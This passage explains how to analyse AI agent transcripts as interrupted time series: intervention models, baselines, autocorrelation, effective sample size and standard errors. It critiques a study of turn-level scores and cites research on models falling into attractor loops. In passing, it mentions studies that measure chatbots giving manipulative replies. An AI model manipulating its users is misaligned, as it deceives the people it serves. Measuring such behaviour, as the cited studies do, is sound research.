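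That is reasonable for four years of national dispensing records. With 20 noisy turns after the event, several shapes will often fit about equally well, and the choice between them may depend on two or three replies. It seems safer to choose one shape before scoring the transcript and report the others as a check. For a reminder, an immediate effect is a natural first guess because the text is in the input to the next reply, but how long the effect lasts is much harder to guess.

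### Box and Tiao's intervention models

In 1975 the statisticians George Box and George Tiao published a more flexible approach in *Intervention Analysis with Applications to Economic and Environmental Problems*, and applied it to smog in Los Angeles and the US consumer price index. They asked whether a change "of the kind expected" had followed a known event (quoted in the textbook chapter *Intervention Analysis*). Their models split the series into the event's effect and a noise process, each with its own dynamics.

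Hamaker and Mulder (2026), in *Interrupted time series model*, explain the approach for a series from a single person, which is close to the case of one transcript. They write the score as yₜ = ηₜ + aₜ, where ηₜ is the effect of the event and aₜ is the noise, which may carry over from turn to turn. A simple rule generates the effect:

ηₜ = δηₜ₋₁ + ωIₜ

Iₜ is 1 when the intervention is present and 0 otherwise, ω is the initial effect, and δ is the share of the effect that carries over from one turn to the next. If the intervention is present only at turn 21, with ω = 1.5 and δ = 0.6, the effect is 1.5 at turn 21, then 0.9, 0.54 and 0.32, and it is below 0.1 by turn 27. If the intervention stays present, the effect at each turn is ω plus δ times the previous turn's effect. With ω = 0.6 and the same δ, the effect is 0.6, then 0.96 and 1.18, and it rises towards ω/(1 − δ) = 1.5.

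An intervention that stays present produces a step if δ = 0. If δ = 1, it produces a ramp, because nothing fades and the effect grows by ω at every turn. Hamaker and Mulder also combine a one-off input of size ω₁ with a lasting one of size ω₂. The effect then starts at ω₁ + ω₂ and settles at ω₂/(1 − δ). (Their article prints 1 + δ, but 1 − δ follows from the rule.) This would suit a reminder that works strongly at first and then leaves a smaller lasting improvement.

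The analyst must still decide whether to code a reminder as a one-off event or a lasting one. Hamaker and Mulder give the example of a hypothetical researcher who teaches people to remember digits in groups. The lesson happens once, but the trick is hard to unlearn, so the researcher codes it as present from then on. A reminder also arrives once and normally stays in the context, which favours the same coding. But its influence may shrink as the conversation grows, in which case coding it as a one-off event with a high δ would fit better.

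A simpler alternative is to add the previous turn's score to the regression as a predictor, but this forces the effect of the event and the after-effects of a chance bad reply to fade at the same rate. Box and Tiao's method models the two separately, so a chance lapse could wear off in two turns and the effect of a reminder in ten.

The drawback is that the analyst has to estimate δ. In the fading example, the effect is large enough to notice for perhaps four turns, and those four noisy scores contain nearly all the information about how fast it fades. Wagner and colleagues mention a minimum of 50 time points for models of this family. Schaffer and colleagues trace that figure to a remark by Box and Gwilym Jenkins and say it has no empirical basis. They think the number needed depends on the noise, and that short series can suffice in simple cases. Instead of estimating δ, an analyst with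 40 turns could fix it at two or three plausible values, put the resulting fading variable into an ordinary regression, and see whether the conclusion changes.

### Baselines that bend, and forecasts from few turns

All these estimates depend on a forecast from the data before the event, but an agent's behaviour often doesn't follow a straight line. For example, a score may improve quickly while the agent learns what the user wants, then level off.

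Suppose the score follows the smooth curve 2 + 0.1t − 0.00125t², which rises from about 2.1 at turn 1 to 4.0 at turn 40, and nothing happens at turn 21. The standard model then gives a level change close to zero and a slope change of −0.05 per turn, so the apparent effect is almost one point by turn 40. The coefficients alone would look much the same if the slope had really changed by that amount. Plotting the residuals eₜ against t can help, because a curve leaves residuals that form an arch on each side of the event.

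Adding a t² term to the baseline would fix this example but make the extrapolation much less precise. With independent noise of standard deviation σ, a straight line fitted to turns 1 to 20 has a standard error of 0.46σ when extended to turn 21 and 1.17σ at turn 40. With a t² term estimated from the same 20 turns, the standard error at turn 40 is 6.4σ. The curve may be closer to the truth on average, but a few odd early scores can throw its later values far off.

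Too few earlier turns have a similar effect. A line fitted to only the five turns before the event has a standard error of about 1.05σ at turn 21 and 7σ at turn 40. With σ = 0.5, that is 3.5 points, more than the whole effect in the worked example. Such a transcript might support a statement about the first reply after the reminder, but not one about the twentieth. (Dependence between turns usually makes matters worse.)

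Wagner and colleagues repeat a general recommendation of 12 data points on each side of the event. That number is of little help for agent transcripts, because it is meant to capture the yearly cycle in monthly data. According to the public health tutorial, more history isn't always better, because the earlier trend may have changed substantially. If an agent spends its first eight turns reading files, for example, the baseline may need to start at turn 9.

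Recent methods allow both the baseline and the effect to be non-linear. In *Multilevel non-linear interrupted time series analysis*, Waken, Wang and colleagues (2025) model the baseline as a random walk, in which each value equals the previous one plus a random step. They model the effect as a spline, a smooth curve with a penalty for bending too much, so the analyst no longer has to choose between a step and a ramp. They still assume that the counterfactual has the correct form, that no other shocks occur after the event, and that a treated series stays treated. The last assumption fails if the harness later cuts the reminder from the context.

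Their method is also multilevel: it estimates the effects in several related series together and pulls each estimate towards the overall average. They tested it on simulated data with nine series of 60 time points, an event at point 41, and effects that were sudden, linear or S-shaped. Compared with separate models, it reduced the error in subgroup effects by up to 20%. With the strongest signals, it detected true differences between subgroups 73–79% of the time, compared with 40–43% for separate models. An operator with nine transcripts of similar jobs could pool them in this way. Pooling isn't possible with a single transcript, where a random-walk baseline could easily absorb a real jump as another random step.

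### Scores with limits

The fitted values in the worked example pass 5 at turn 37. If the score is a judge's grade from 1 to 5, the real scores would level off near 5. A straight-line model would then show a smaller slope change, or even a negative one, even though the agent had kept improving in ways the scale could not measure.

For a yes/no score, such as whether the agent refused a request, the analyst can apply the same four coefficients to the log-odds:

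log(pₜ/(1 − pₜ)) = b₀ + b₁t + b₂Dₜ + b₃Pₜ

Here pₜ is the probability of refusal at turn t, which always lies between 0 and 1. A level change of 1.5 multiplies the odds of refusal by about 4.5. This raises a counterfactual probability of 10% to 33%, one of 50% to 82%, and one of 90% to 98%. The effect in percentage points therefore varies from turn to turn even when b₃ is 0, so the analyst should convert both the fitted and the counterfactual log-odds into probabilities before subtracting.

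In a short transcript, the agent can comply at all 20 turns before the reminder and refuse at all 20 after it. No finite value of b₂ then fits best, because a larger one always fits slightly better. Software may report a very large coefficient with an even larger standard error, although the shift is obvious in a plot. The standard remedies are to penalise large coefficients or use a Bayesian prior, but the size of the estimate then depends partly on which penalty or prior the analyst chooses.

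### Adding a comparison series

The forecast is weakest when something else could have changed at the same turn. A comparison series that the event did not affect can help, such as one from a second run of the same task without the reminder. *Are We in Control?*, a simulation study of such designs, describes this kind of series as a "real-world" counterfactual. *Conducting interrupted time-series analysis for single- and multiple-group comparisons* (Linden, 2015) provides a command for the statistics program Stata that runs the analysis with or without a comparison series.

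The analyst stacks the two series and adds a variable G, which is 1 for the transcript with the reminder and 0 for the comparison:

yₜ = b₀ + b₁t + b₂Dₜ + b₃Pₜ + G(b₄ + b₅t + b₆Dₜ + b₇Pₜ) + eₜ

The first four coefficients now describe the comparison transcript, and b₂ and b₃ measure any shift in it at turn 21, where nobody intervened. The coefficients b₄ and b₅ allow the two transcripts to start at different levels and follow different trends. The estimates of interest are b₆ and b₇, the extra changes in level and slope in the transcript with the reminder. *Impact of legislative reform on coercive measure use*, a study of child psychiatry in Stockholm, uses this equation for the logarithm of the expected count, with young adults in the same region as one comparison group.

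Suppose both transcripts move on to an easier part of the task at turn 21, and the comparison transcript's score jumps by 0.4 and then gains an extra 0.02 per turn. Subtracting these changes from the 1.5 and 0.05 in the worked example gives b₆ = 1.1 and b₇ = 0.03, so the estimated effect at turn 40 is 1.67 instead of 2.45. The accuracy of this correction depends on how well the transcripts match, and the subtraction adds noise. If the transcripts are independent and equally noisy, the standard error of b₆ is about 1.4 times that of the level change estimated from one transcript alone.

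When there is no second transcript for comparison, the analyst can use a second score from the same transcript. Wagner and colleagues describe a study of New Jersey's decision to stop paying for drugs it considered ineffective. The researchers also tracked the use of insulin, digoxin (a heart drug) and eye ointments, which the decision should not have affected, and it stayed stable. Similarly, if a reminder concerns only the format of an agent's replies, the analyst could also track their factual accuracy. If both scores jumped at the same time, that would suggest that the requests had become easier, though the reminder could also have made the agent more careful in general.

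## Why are turns in generated text not independent, and how strong is the dependence?

The usual standard errors for a segmented regression assume independent noise, meaning that the gap between the score and the fitted line at one turn doesn't help predict the gap at the next. In a transcript, neighbouring scores tend to be similar, so each new score adds less information than an independent observation would.

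Turns in a transcript depend on each other for several reasons. Earlier replies stay in the context, so the model can copy their tone or build on their mistakes. The user reacts to each reply, and a curt answer may provoke an irritated message that draws another curt answer. Topics last for several turns, so an agent that is worse at tax questions than at travel questions will get its poor scores in a block. Rolling scores also reuse earlier turns, so neighbouring five-turn averages correlate at 0.8 even when the individual scores are independent.

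The user's messages may account for much of the dependence. Lu and colleagues concluded that a reply's position on the Assistant Axis depends mainly on the latest message, not on the model's previous position. They add that the message itself depends on the conversation so far, and a rough calculation from their results supports this. If successive messages were unrelated and everything else were noise, a message would predict 27–38% of the change in position between replies, about half the share it predicts of the position itself. The actual figure was 10%, which suggests that successive messages pushed the model in similar directions. This would link the positions even if the model's earlier replies did not directly affect its later ones.

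### Lag-1 autocorrelation and effective sample size

The lag-1 autocorrelation, r, is the correlation between each score and the one before it:

r = Σ(yₜ − ȳ)(yₜ₋₁ − ȳ) / Σ(yₜ − ȳ)²

Here ȳ is the mean score, and the sum in the numerator starts at turn 2. A value near 1 means the score changes slowly from turn to turn, and a negative value means high scores tend to follow low ones.

For an interrupted time series, the analyst should calculate r from the residuals of the fitted lines, because a real shift also makes neighbouring raw scores similar. Suppose a score averages 2.0 for 20 turns and 3.5 for the next 20, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.5. The raw scores have an r of about 0.64, all of it due to the shift.

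The simplest model of dependent noise is the AR(1) model, uₜ = ruₜ₋₁ + eₜ, in which each deviation is a fixed fraction of the previous one plus new noise. The correlation between turns k apart is then rᵏ. With r = 0.8, it is 0.33 after five turns and 0.11 after ten.

Positive autocorrelation makes an average less precise, because chance highs and lows come in runs that take longer to cancel out. The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would give an equally precise average. *SOMA* (2026), a paper on using small models to run long conversations more cheaply, gives the general formula:

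n_eff = n / (1 + 2Σ(1 − k/n)rₖ)

The sum runs over all lags k from 1 to n − 1, and rₖ is the autocorrelation at lag k. For AR(1) noise in a long series, this simplifies to:

n_eff = n(1 − r)/(1 + r)

With n = 200 and r = 0.8, n_eff is 200 × 0.2/1.8, or about 22. The average of the 200 scores is therefore only as precise as the average of 22 independent ones, and its standard error is three times what the usual formula gives. The simplified formula slightly underestimates n_eff for short transcripts. For 30 turns with r = 0.8, it gives 3.3 instead of the 3.9 from the full sum.

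A bigger problem is that 30 turns are too few to estimate r precisely. If the true value is 0.5, estimates have a standard error of about 0.16 and are about 0.1 too low on average. The number of effective turns would be 20 if r were 0.2, but only about five if r were 0.7.

### Measurements from 202 conversations

The most detailed measurements for chatbots come from *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (Schessl, 2026). Schessl looked for turn-level scores that correlate with manipulative replies in 202 conversations between five German-speaking users and ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini or Claude. The conversations contained 11,639 turn pairs (a user's message and the reply), with a median of about 36 per conversation and a maximum of 507. Schessl calculated 66 scores, and Claude Opus 4.6 labelled every turn pair for three properties, including manipulation.

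Schessl calculated r within each conversation and averaged the results. Embedding velocity, the distance between the embeddings of successive turns, had the lowest value, 0.057. The average r was about 0.5 for measures of wording and structure, 0.910 for averages over 20 turns, and 0.928 for running totals. By the simplified formula, 11,639 values of a running total carry as much information as about 435 independent values. These r values come from raw scores, so trends and real shifts within conversations also raised them.

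Schessl then tested which scores correlated with which labels, at first treating all 11,639 turn pairs as independent. After correcting for the number of tests, Schessl found 81 significant score-label pairings. Schessl retested these with n_eff in place of n, and again with a bootstrap that resampled whole conversations to keep each conversation's turns together. Only 47 pairings passed both retests, so 42% failed at least one. Of about 30 recent papers that Schessl surveyed, 26 had not corrected for dependence between turns.

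Schessl set aside 50 conversations to check whether the correction picks out findings that replicate. Across the other 152 conversations, 44 pairings passed the corrected tests, and 25 of those (57%) were significant in the same direction in the conversations set aside. Another 30 pairings passed only the uncorrected test, and 9 of those (30%) replicated.

This suggests that the findings that passed correction are more trustworthy, but the comparison is weaker than it looks. All 74 pairings use the same 50 conversations, and many of the scores are related, so they are not 74 independent trials. Any stricter test would also select stronger associations, which replicate more often anyway. A 30% replication rate is far above the 2.5% expected by chance in a given direction, so some findings that failed correction were probably real but weak. Conversations by the same person may also resemble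 each other, and with only five users, resampling conversations does little to account for that.

### Does high autocorrelation predict which findings fail?

The results for the manipulation label don't support Schessl's claim that a score's autocorrelation, rather than its raw effect size, "determines whether a finding is real".

| Average r | Types of score | Significant before correction | Survived |
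|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06–0.21 | Embedding velocity, direction, compression, turn-to-turn changes, derived features | 20 | 11 (55%) |
| 0.35–0.50 | Cycle measures, distance from a reference, wording, interaction terms | 18 | 11 (61%) |
| 0.70–0.93 | Timestamps, rolling averages, running totals | 6 | 5 (83%) |

All three rolling averages had an r of 0.91 and survived, while both compression scores had an r of 0.11 and failed. Schessl reports a loss of 14% among "memoryless" scores and 33% among the rest, but that comparison leaves out the compression scores and the derived features, which also have low average autocorrelation. The numbers are too small to show that autocorrelation helps, though I see no sign in them that it hurts.

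The rolling averages probably survived because they were strongly associated with the label. In a related example, smoothing one score raised its correlation with a label from 0.08 to 0.16. Smoothing also cut the effective sample size from 10,394 to 2,033, but the stronger correlation more than made up for that.

Schessl also applied the wrong formula. The expression n(1 − r)/(1 + r) describes the mean of one series. For the correlation between two unrelated AR(1) series with lag-1 values r₁ and r₂, the standard approximation is:

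n_eff = n(1 − r₁r₂)/(1 + r₁r₂)

In Schessl's worked example, a score with lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.8 has a correlation of 0.15 with a yes/no label over 200 turns. The uncorrected p-value is 0.034. Correcting for the score's autocorrelation alone reduces the effective sample size to 22 turns and raises the p-value to 0.51. But the correction should also account for the label's autocorrelation. If that is 0.5 at lag 1, the effective sample size is 86 and the p-value is about 0.17. If the label is independent from turn to turn, the effective sample size is the full 200 and the p-value remains 0.034.

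For the same reason, a pooled test on highly autocorrelated scores would give about 5% false positives with independent random labels, not the roughly 70% claimed in Schessl's appendix. When the labels are coin flips, every arrangement with the same number of heads is equally likely, however smoothly the score moves. The 70% figure is based on a standard error 5.2 times too small, which would happen only if the label hardly ever changed.

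The before-and-after indicator Dₜ in an interrupted time series is such a label because it changes only once. The effective sample size is therefore approximately n(1 − r)/(1 + r) when comparing average scores before and after a reminder in a long transcript, and ignoring autocorrelation can produce many false findings.

### Negative dependence, and the case against routine differencing

Autocorrelation can be negative, which makes averages more precise than the usual formula implies, contrary to Schessl's description of the bias as "inflation, never deflation". With r = −0.3, an average of 200 scores is as precise as one of 371 independent scores. Pouw and Holler (2022) found negative lag-1 autocorrelation in the timing of turns in human telephone calls, where a longer gap before one speaker's turn tended to be followed by a shorter gap before the next.

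Some model behaviour may also show weak or negative dependence. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) had models rewrite a passage over eight turns under fixed rules while the user made conflicting requests. At each turn, they measured how far the model's word probabilities diverged from those of GPT-4.1. They regressed the change in divergence on the current divergence and interpreted the negative slopes as a restoring force that keeps drift bounded.

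However, independent noise also gives a negative slope, because the value after a chance high is usually closer to the average. The slope equals the lag-1 coefficient minus 1, so independent noise gives −1. Without reminders, the slopes were −1.05 for Llama 3.1 70B and −1.43 for Llama 3.1 8B, which imply coefficients of −0.05 and −0.43. These runs therefore show little sign of positive dependence. But an eight-turn series contains only seven changes, and estimates from such short series are biased downwards, so the true dependence could still be moderately positive.

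To reduce autocorrelation, Schessl advises researchers to prefer the differences between consecutive turns (yₜ − yₜ₋₁) to raw scores. This works well for a running total, because the difference is what each turn added. In Schessl's strongest example, differencing cut the autocorrelation (r) from 0.93 to 0.12.

Differencing the scores is a poor choice for most interrupted time series. It turns a lasting jump of 1.5 at turn 21 into a single difference of 1.5, with zeros on both sides. If the noise is independent, with standard deviation σ and no trend, the difference between the means of the 20 turns before and the 20 turns after the jump has a standard error of 0.32σ. The single difference at turn 21 has a standard error of 1.41σ, more than four times as large. Differencing independent noise also creates an autocorrelation of −0.5 between neighbouring differences. Differencing makes more sense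 when the noise is close to a random walk, because the last score before the jump then holds nearly all the useful information about the earlier level.

### Dependence over longer distances

In an AR(1) model, autocorrelation shrinks by the same factor with each additional turn of distance. In written language, it can eventually fall much more slowly. *States of LLM-generated Texts and Phase Transitions between them* (2025) lists about twenty studies of human texts in which autocorrelation falls as a power of distance, and notes that far fewer studies cover generated text. One of those few, *Autocorrelations Decay in Texts and Applicability Limits of Language Models* (2023), found larger and more persistent autocorrelation in text from the early models GPT-2 and S4 than in natural text.

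*A Tale of Two Structures* (Alabdulmohsin and Steiner, 2025) compared human documents with over 240,000 articles generated by Gemini 1.0 Pro, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B. The study measured how surprising each token was to a language model and summarised the long-range dependence with the Hurst exponent, H. H is 0.5 for independent values and approaches 1 for highly predictable ones. It was about 0.65 for human language. For generated text, H varied more and was often higher, especially with chat-trained models at low temperature (a setting that makes word choice less random). But the differences were small on average, and H was slightly lower for generated legal texts than for human ones.

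If turn-level scores had an H of 0.65, the effective sample size would be roughly n^0.7. Two hundred turns would count as about 41 independent ones, and making a transcript four times as long would increase its effective sample size only 2.6 times. But the measurements come from tokens within 400-token documents, so this calculation only illustrates what long memory would do. Alabdulmohsin and Steiner also warn that the exponents may be unreliable for individual documents, which would apply to a single transcript too.

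Long conversations between models can also settle into a lasting pattern, which researchers call an attractor state. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues, 2025), Mistral Nemo and Llama 2 13B, neither trained to chat, took turns continuing each other's text. Each model read only the other's latest output. Of 50 conversations of 25 turns each, 35 fell into repetition, which usually lasted to the end. The repetition began early in some conversations and in the final few turns of others.

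More recent chat models also settle into patterns, though less crudely. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. When a model debated a copy of itself, its replies started out similar to those of other models, then moved towards a region of embedding space characteristic of that model. In debates between different models, Claude Haiku's partners moved towards its habits, such as commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced by its partners.

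One of their statistics is not evidence for separate regions. They divide the average squared distance between two models' endpoints by the spread of one model's endpoints, and treat values above 1 as a sign of separation. But that distance already includes the spread of both groups, so the ratio cannot be below 1 even if the two groups have the same centre. Their reruns are more convincing. Selected debates ended in similar places when repeated with three random seeds, and models still moved to separate regions when neither side had a position to defend.

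Ko and Geiping also describe Anthropic's earlier finding that about 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy slightly exaggerates the other's tendencies.

An AR(1) model poorly describes a transcript in which the conversation falls into a loop. If the loop starts at turn 12, the scores vary as usual until then, jump, and then barely change. The autocorrelation r for the whole transcript would be high, but it wouldn't accurately describe the turns before or after the jump. An analysis could also attribute the jump to a reminder that happened to arrive at turn 12. Human users probably break many loops by changing the subject, so this problem seems more likely when agents talk to each other or run unattended.

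### Correlated noise or carry-over?

Correlated noise and carry-over can produce the same autocorrelation. With correlated noise, something outside the replies, such as a hard topic, lowers several scores in a row, so rewriting a poor reply at turn 12 would not improve turn 13. With carry-over, the reply at turn 12 itself affects turn 13, so rewriting it would help.

The distinction changes how an intervention works. The simplest carry-over model is the regression that includes the previous turn's score as a predictor:

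yₜ = c + φyₜ₋₁ + ωDₜ + eₜ

Here φ is the share of each score that carries over to the next. The effect of a lasting intervention builds up as in Box and Tiao's rule, with φ in place of δ. With φ = 0.5 and a push of ω = 1 at every turn, the effect starts at 1 and settles at 2. If only the noise is correlated, with r = 0.5, the same push produces an effect of 1 at once and stays there. An analyst cannot tell the two processes apart from the baseline, because the scores before the intervention look the same in both cases. In this example, an analyst who fits the carry-over model and reports only ω would understate the lasting effect by half.

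Researchers can test whether earlier turns affect later ones by editing the history. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with numbers attached and asked them to add one number to a running total at each turn. They then replaced a set share of the model's earlier answers with wrong ones. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, even though they counted an answer as correct if it added the new number correctly to a wrong total. Very large models were also affected. Qwen3 models that reason before answering were not, even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning did not refer back to those answers.

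Reasoning may not protect models on every task. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that failed attempts in the context cut performance by 10–20% across 11 models and eight reasoning tasks, and that the new mistakes resembled the old ones in structure. Telling the model that an attempt was wrong did not eliminate the effect. The difference may arise because a failed attempt at the same problem offers a line of reasoning to follow, while an old running total does not.

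Carry-over seems inconsistent in more ordinary tasks. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, took conversations in which the user revealed a task piece by piece, replaced all the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", and replayed the same user messages. Across 2,973 conversations and five models, the average final score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577, but the effect varied widely by task. Scores rose by 0.22 on tasks that required function calls and fell by 0.13 on coding, where the earlier replies were evidently useful. Replacements as long as the original replies had almost the same effect as short ones, so the shorter context doesn't explain the result.

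They also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone worse than the same task given in one message. On average, 57.6% of the replacements in a conversation changed nothing, but 63.7% of the conversations had at least one replacement that helped. The second figure probably overstates carry-over, because they chose conversations that had gone badly and compared each edited version with the original score, so some would have improved on a plain rerun. When they repeated 60 of the most influential edits twice more, only 43 gave the same kind of result all three times.

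These replays leave out carry-over through the user, who might have written something different after a different reply. Carry-over may also be weaker in real chats. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that many real multi-turn conversations don't inherently depend on earlier turns, and suggests that developers could often remove past replies from the context.

Where carry-over exists, it may not fade as it does in the model with φ. Li and colleagues found almost no relationship between the effect of replacing a reply and the reply's distance from the final message (a correlation of −0.005). *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches a model in which past errors keep their full weight. The chance of failure at turn t is then q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹, where q is the chance with a clean history and c is the weight of earlier errors. With q = 1% and c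 = 0.1, the chance of failure reaches 6% at turn 20 and 41% at turn 40. Nobody has fitted this model to data, and it breaks down as the probability approaches 1. But if errors accumulated this way, the agent's behaviour would keep getting worse without any new event, and a straight line fitted to the first 20 turns would badly underestimate later failures.

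## Which standard errors and tests hold up in a single short transcript?

The standard error that regression software reports for each coefficient estimates how far the coefficient would typically differ from its true value if the same process ran many times with fresh noise. In a short transcript, this standard error is usually too small. Correcting it requires an estimate of how strongly neighbouring turns depend on each other, and 20 to 50 turns are too few to estimate that well.

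### The 40-turn example with noise added

In the earlier example, a reminder after turn 20 of 40 produces a level change of 1.5 and a slope change of 0.05 per turn. If the noise is independent with a standard deviation of 1, the baseline's forecast for turn 21 has a variance of 0.216, and the later line's value at that turn has a variance of 0.186. These add up to 0.402, so the level change has a standard error of 0.63. Its t value (the estimate divided by its standard error) is about 2.4, with a p-value of about 0.02. The slope change has a standard error of 0.055 and a t value of only 0.9.

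If the noise follows an AR(1) model with a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.5, the effective sample size falls to a third, and every standard error grows by a factor of roughly √3, or 1.7. The t value of the level change drops to about 1.4, which is too low to show that the reminder had an effect.

That factor is correct for the average of a long series, but it overcorrects for a jump. A chance deviation at turn 20 partly carries over to turn 21, so some of it cancels when the analyst subtracts one line from the other. An exact calculation gives a standard error of 0.94 and a t value of 1.6.

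| Lag-1 autocorrelation | Rough factor | Ordinary regression, exact | Generalised least squares, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| 0.8 | 1.90 | 1.10 | 0.64 |

Generalised least squares accounts for the dependence between turns when fitting the regression lines. The last column assumes that the analyst knows the autocorrelation exactly. When the autocorrelation is 0.8, each deviation largely repeats the one before, so comparing the turns on either side of the reminder removes most of the noise. This comparison doesn't make the slope change easier to estimate, and its standard error in ordinary regression rises from 0.055 to 0.089 and then to 0.12.

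Ordinary software doesn't report these corrected values. With an autocorrelation of 0.5, it would give a standard error of about 0.57 for the level change, when the true figure is 0.94. The reported value is even lower than 0.63 because the fitted lines follow runs of dependent noise, which shrinks the residuals. By a rough calculation, a test at the 5% level using the reported value would find a level change in about one in five transcripts where none had occurred.

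### Why short series hide their autocorrelation

The residuals from a fitted line look less autocorrelated than the noise was, because the line tilts towards any run of high or low scores. A correction based on autocorrelation estimated from those residuals is therefore too small.

The bias is already noticeable when the analyst subtracts only a mean. Krone, Albers and Timmerman (2015), in *A comparative simulation study of AR(1) estimators in short time series*, give it as roughly −(1 + 4r)/n for the usual estimator. With a true r of 0.5, that is −0.075 for 40 turns and −0.15 for 20. For six points and an r of 0.9, the formula predicts a bias of −0.77, and an earlier simulation produced −0.73. Krone and colleagues add that Box and Jenkins advised using at least 50 points to keep this bias within reasonable limits.

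Segmented regression subtracts two whole lines, so the problem is worse. These are approximate averages for the residuals of the standard model, with the event in the middle:

| True autocorrelation | Average estimate, 40 turns | Average estimate, 20 turns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.10 |

Putting 0.31 into the rough formula would multiply the standard errors by 1.4 instead of 1.7. With 20 turns there would be almost nothing to correct.

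Published data show the same pattern. Turner, Karahalios and colleagues (2021) reanalysed 190 public health series in *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies*. The median autocorrelation estimates were 0.04 and 0.05 with two common methods, and 0.20 with a method designed to reduce the bias. In the series with at least 100 points, all three medians were between 0.19 and 0.23. The very low medians are therefore probably due more to the series being short than to the data being independent.

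### Checking the residuals

The Durbin-Watson test compares each residual with the one before:

DW = Σ(eₜ − eₜ₋₁)² / Σeₜ²

The Durbin-Watson (DW) statistic is roughly 2(1 − r), where r is the estimated lag-1 autocorrelation, so a value near 2 suggests no lag-1 autocorrelation and a value well below 2 suggests positive autocorrelation. For 40 turns and the three predictors of the standard model, the test detects positive autocorrelation if DW is below about 1.34, detects none if it is above about 1.66, and is inconclusive in between. With a true autocorrelation of 0.5, the average estimate of 0.31 gives a DW of about 1.4, which is inconclusive.

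*Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series* (Turner, Forbes and colleagues, 2021) measured how often the test detects autocorrelation in simulated series. With 48 points and an autocorrelation of 0.2, the test detected it in 7% of series, wrongly reported none in 63% and was inconclusive in the rest. With 24 points, it detected even an autocorrelation of 0.8 only 26% of the time, and with fewer than 12 points it never detected any.

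The Ljung-Box test covers several lags at once. It computes

Q = n(n + 2) Σ rₖ²/(n − k)

over lags 1 to h, and compares Q with a chi-squared distribution. Waken and colleagues used it to check whether their random-walk baseline had absorbed the dependence in their data. With 40 turns and only lag 1, the estimated autocorrelation must exceed 0.30 to be significant. That is about its average value when the truth is 0.5, so the test would miss roughly half of such cases. Including more lags helps if the dependence skips a few turns, but otherwise mostly adds noise.

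Many analysts use a test for autocorrelation to decide whether they need to correct for it. Turner and colleagues advise against this, and recommend the Durbin-Watson test only for series longer than 100 points. We have good reason to expect dependence in a transcript before looking at any data, and a negative result from a test that usually misses dependence is a poor reason to assume independence.

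### What each correction does

Newey-West standard errors change the estimated uncertainty but not the fitted lines. The method multiplies together residuals that are one turn apart, two turns apart and so on, along with their predictor values, and adds these products to the variance estimate, with smaller weights at longer lags. It assumes nothing about the form of the dependence except that it is negligible beyond a chosen number of lags, L.

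*Multiple-group (Controlled) Interrupted Time Series Analysis with Higher-Order Autoregressive Errors* (Linden, 2026) gives a standard rule that sets L, the number of lags, to the whole-number part of 4(n/100)^(2/9). For 40 turns this gives three lags, with weights of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. If r is 0.5, the variance of a long average is 3 times what it would be under independence, but these weights give a factor of only 2.1, even with perfectly estimated autocorrelations. If r is 0.8, they give 3.1 when the true factor is 9. The residuals of a short transcript also understate the autocorrelations, which makes the correction even smaller.

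Prais-Winsten regression is a form of generalised least squares that assumes AR(1) noise. The analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Fit the ordinary segmented regression and estimate r from its residuals.
2. Replace each score yₜ with yₜ − ryₜ₋₁, and do the same to every predictor, including the constant.
3. Multiply the first turn's values by √(1 − r²), which keeps that turn in the analysis. (The older Cochrane-Orcutt method drops it.)
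4. Refit the regression, re-estimate r and repeat until r settles.

With r = 0.5, the transformed variable for the level change is 0 before the reminder, 1 at turn 21 and 0.5 afterwards, so the regression relies more on the first reply after the reminder. This makes sense for an abrupt jump, but it makes one odd reply at turn 21 more damaging. The method treats the estimated r as the true value, so an estimate that is too low gives standard errors that are too small.

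A regression with ARIMA errors estimates the lines and the noise model together, by maximum likelihood. The simplest version uses AR(1) noise and gives nearly the same lines as Prais-Winsten. More complex versions let the noise depend on several earlier deviations and shocks, and analysts often use software to select a version by fit. A 30-turn transcript has too little data to select reliably among many versions, and the final standard errors usually don't account for the version having been selected using the same data.

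Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) is designed to reduce the bias. In the 40-turn example, it estimates r from 36 combinations of the scores that don't depend on the four regression coefficients, then estimates the coefficients. It still assumes the analyst has the right noise model, and in short series the fitting procedure sometimes fails to converge.

Analysts can add the Satterthwaite adjustment, which allows for uncertainty in the standard error itself by lowering the degrees of freedom, in effect the amount of information used to estimate that standard error. Fewer degrees of freedom make the interval wider, so a 95% interval extends 2.03 standard errors each way with 36 degrees of freedom and 2.57 with 5.

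### How the methods perform in simulations

In simulations the true effect is known, so researchers can count how often a 95% interval contains it. This share is called the coverage and should be 95%. Turner and colleagues generated 10,000 series for each of 800 scenarios, with 6 to 100 points, an event in the middle and autocorrelations from 0 to 0.8. Every method estimated the level and slope changes correctly on average, but underestimated the autocorrelation in short series.

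Coverage was mostly below 95%. For ordinary regression, it fell as autocorrelated series got longer. Newey-West intervals usually covered less than 90%, except in the longest series with weak autocorrelation. REML with the Satterthwaite adjustment was the only correction to reach 95%, and with more than 30 points it often exceeded that, which reduced power (the chance of detecting a real effect). With 24 points, it came close to 95% for autocorrelations up to 0.6, and the team recommends 24 points as the bare minimum. Below about 12 points, ordinary regression did best, because autocorrelation was estimated so poorly that correcting for it did more harm than ignoring it.

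Bottomley, Ooko and colleagues (*In praise of Prais‐Winsten*, 2023) simulated noise whose dependence lasted exactly three steps, so it was not AR(1). They used 20 patterns of autocorrelation and series of 20, 50, 100 and 300 points.

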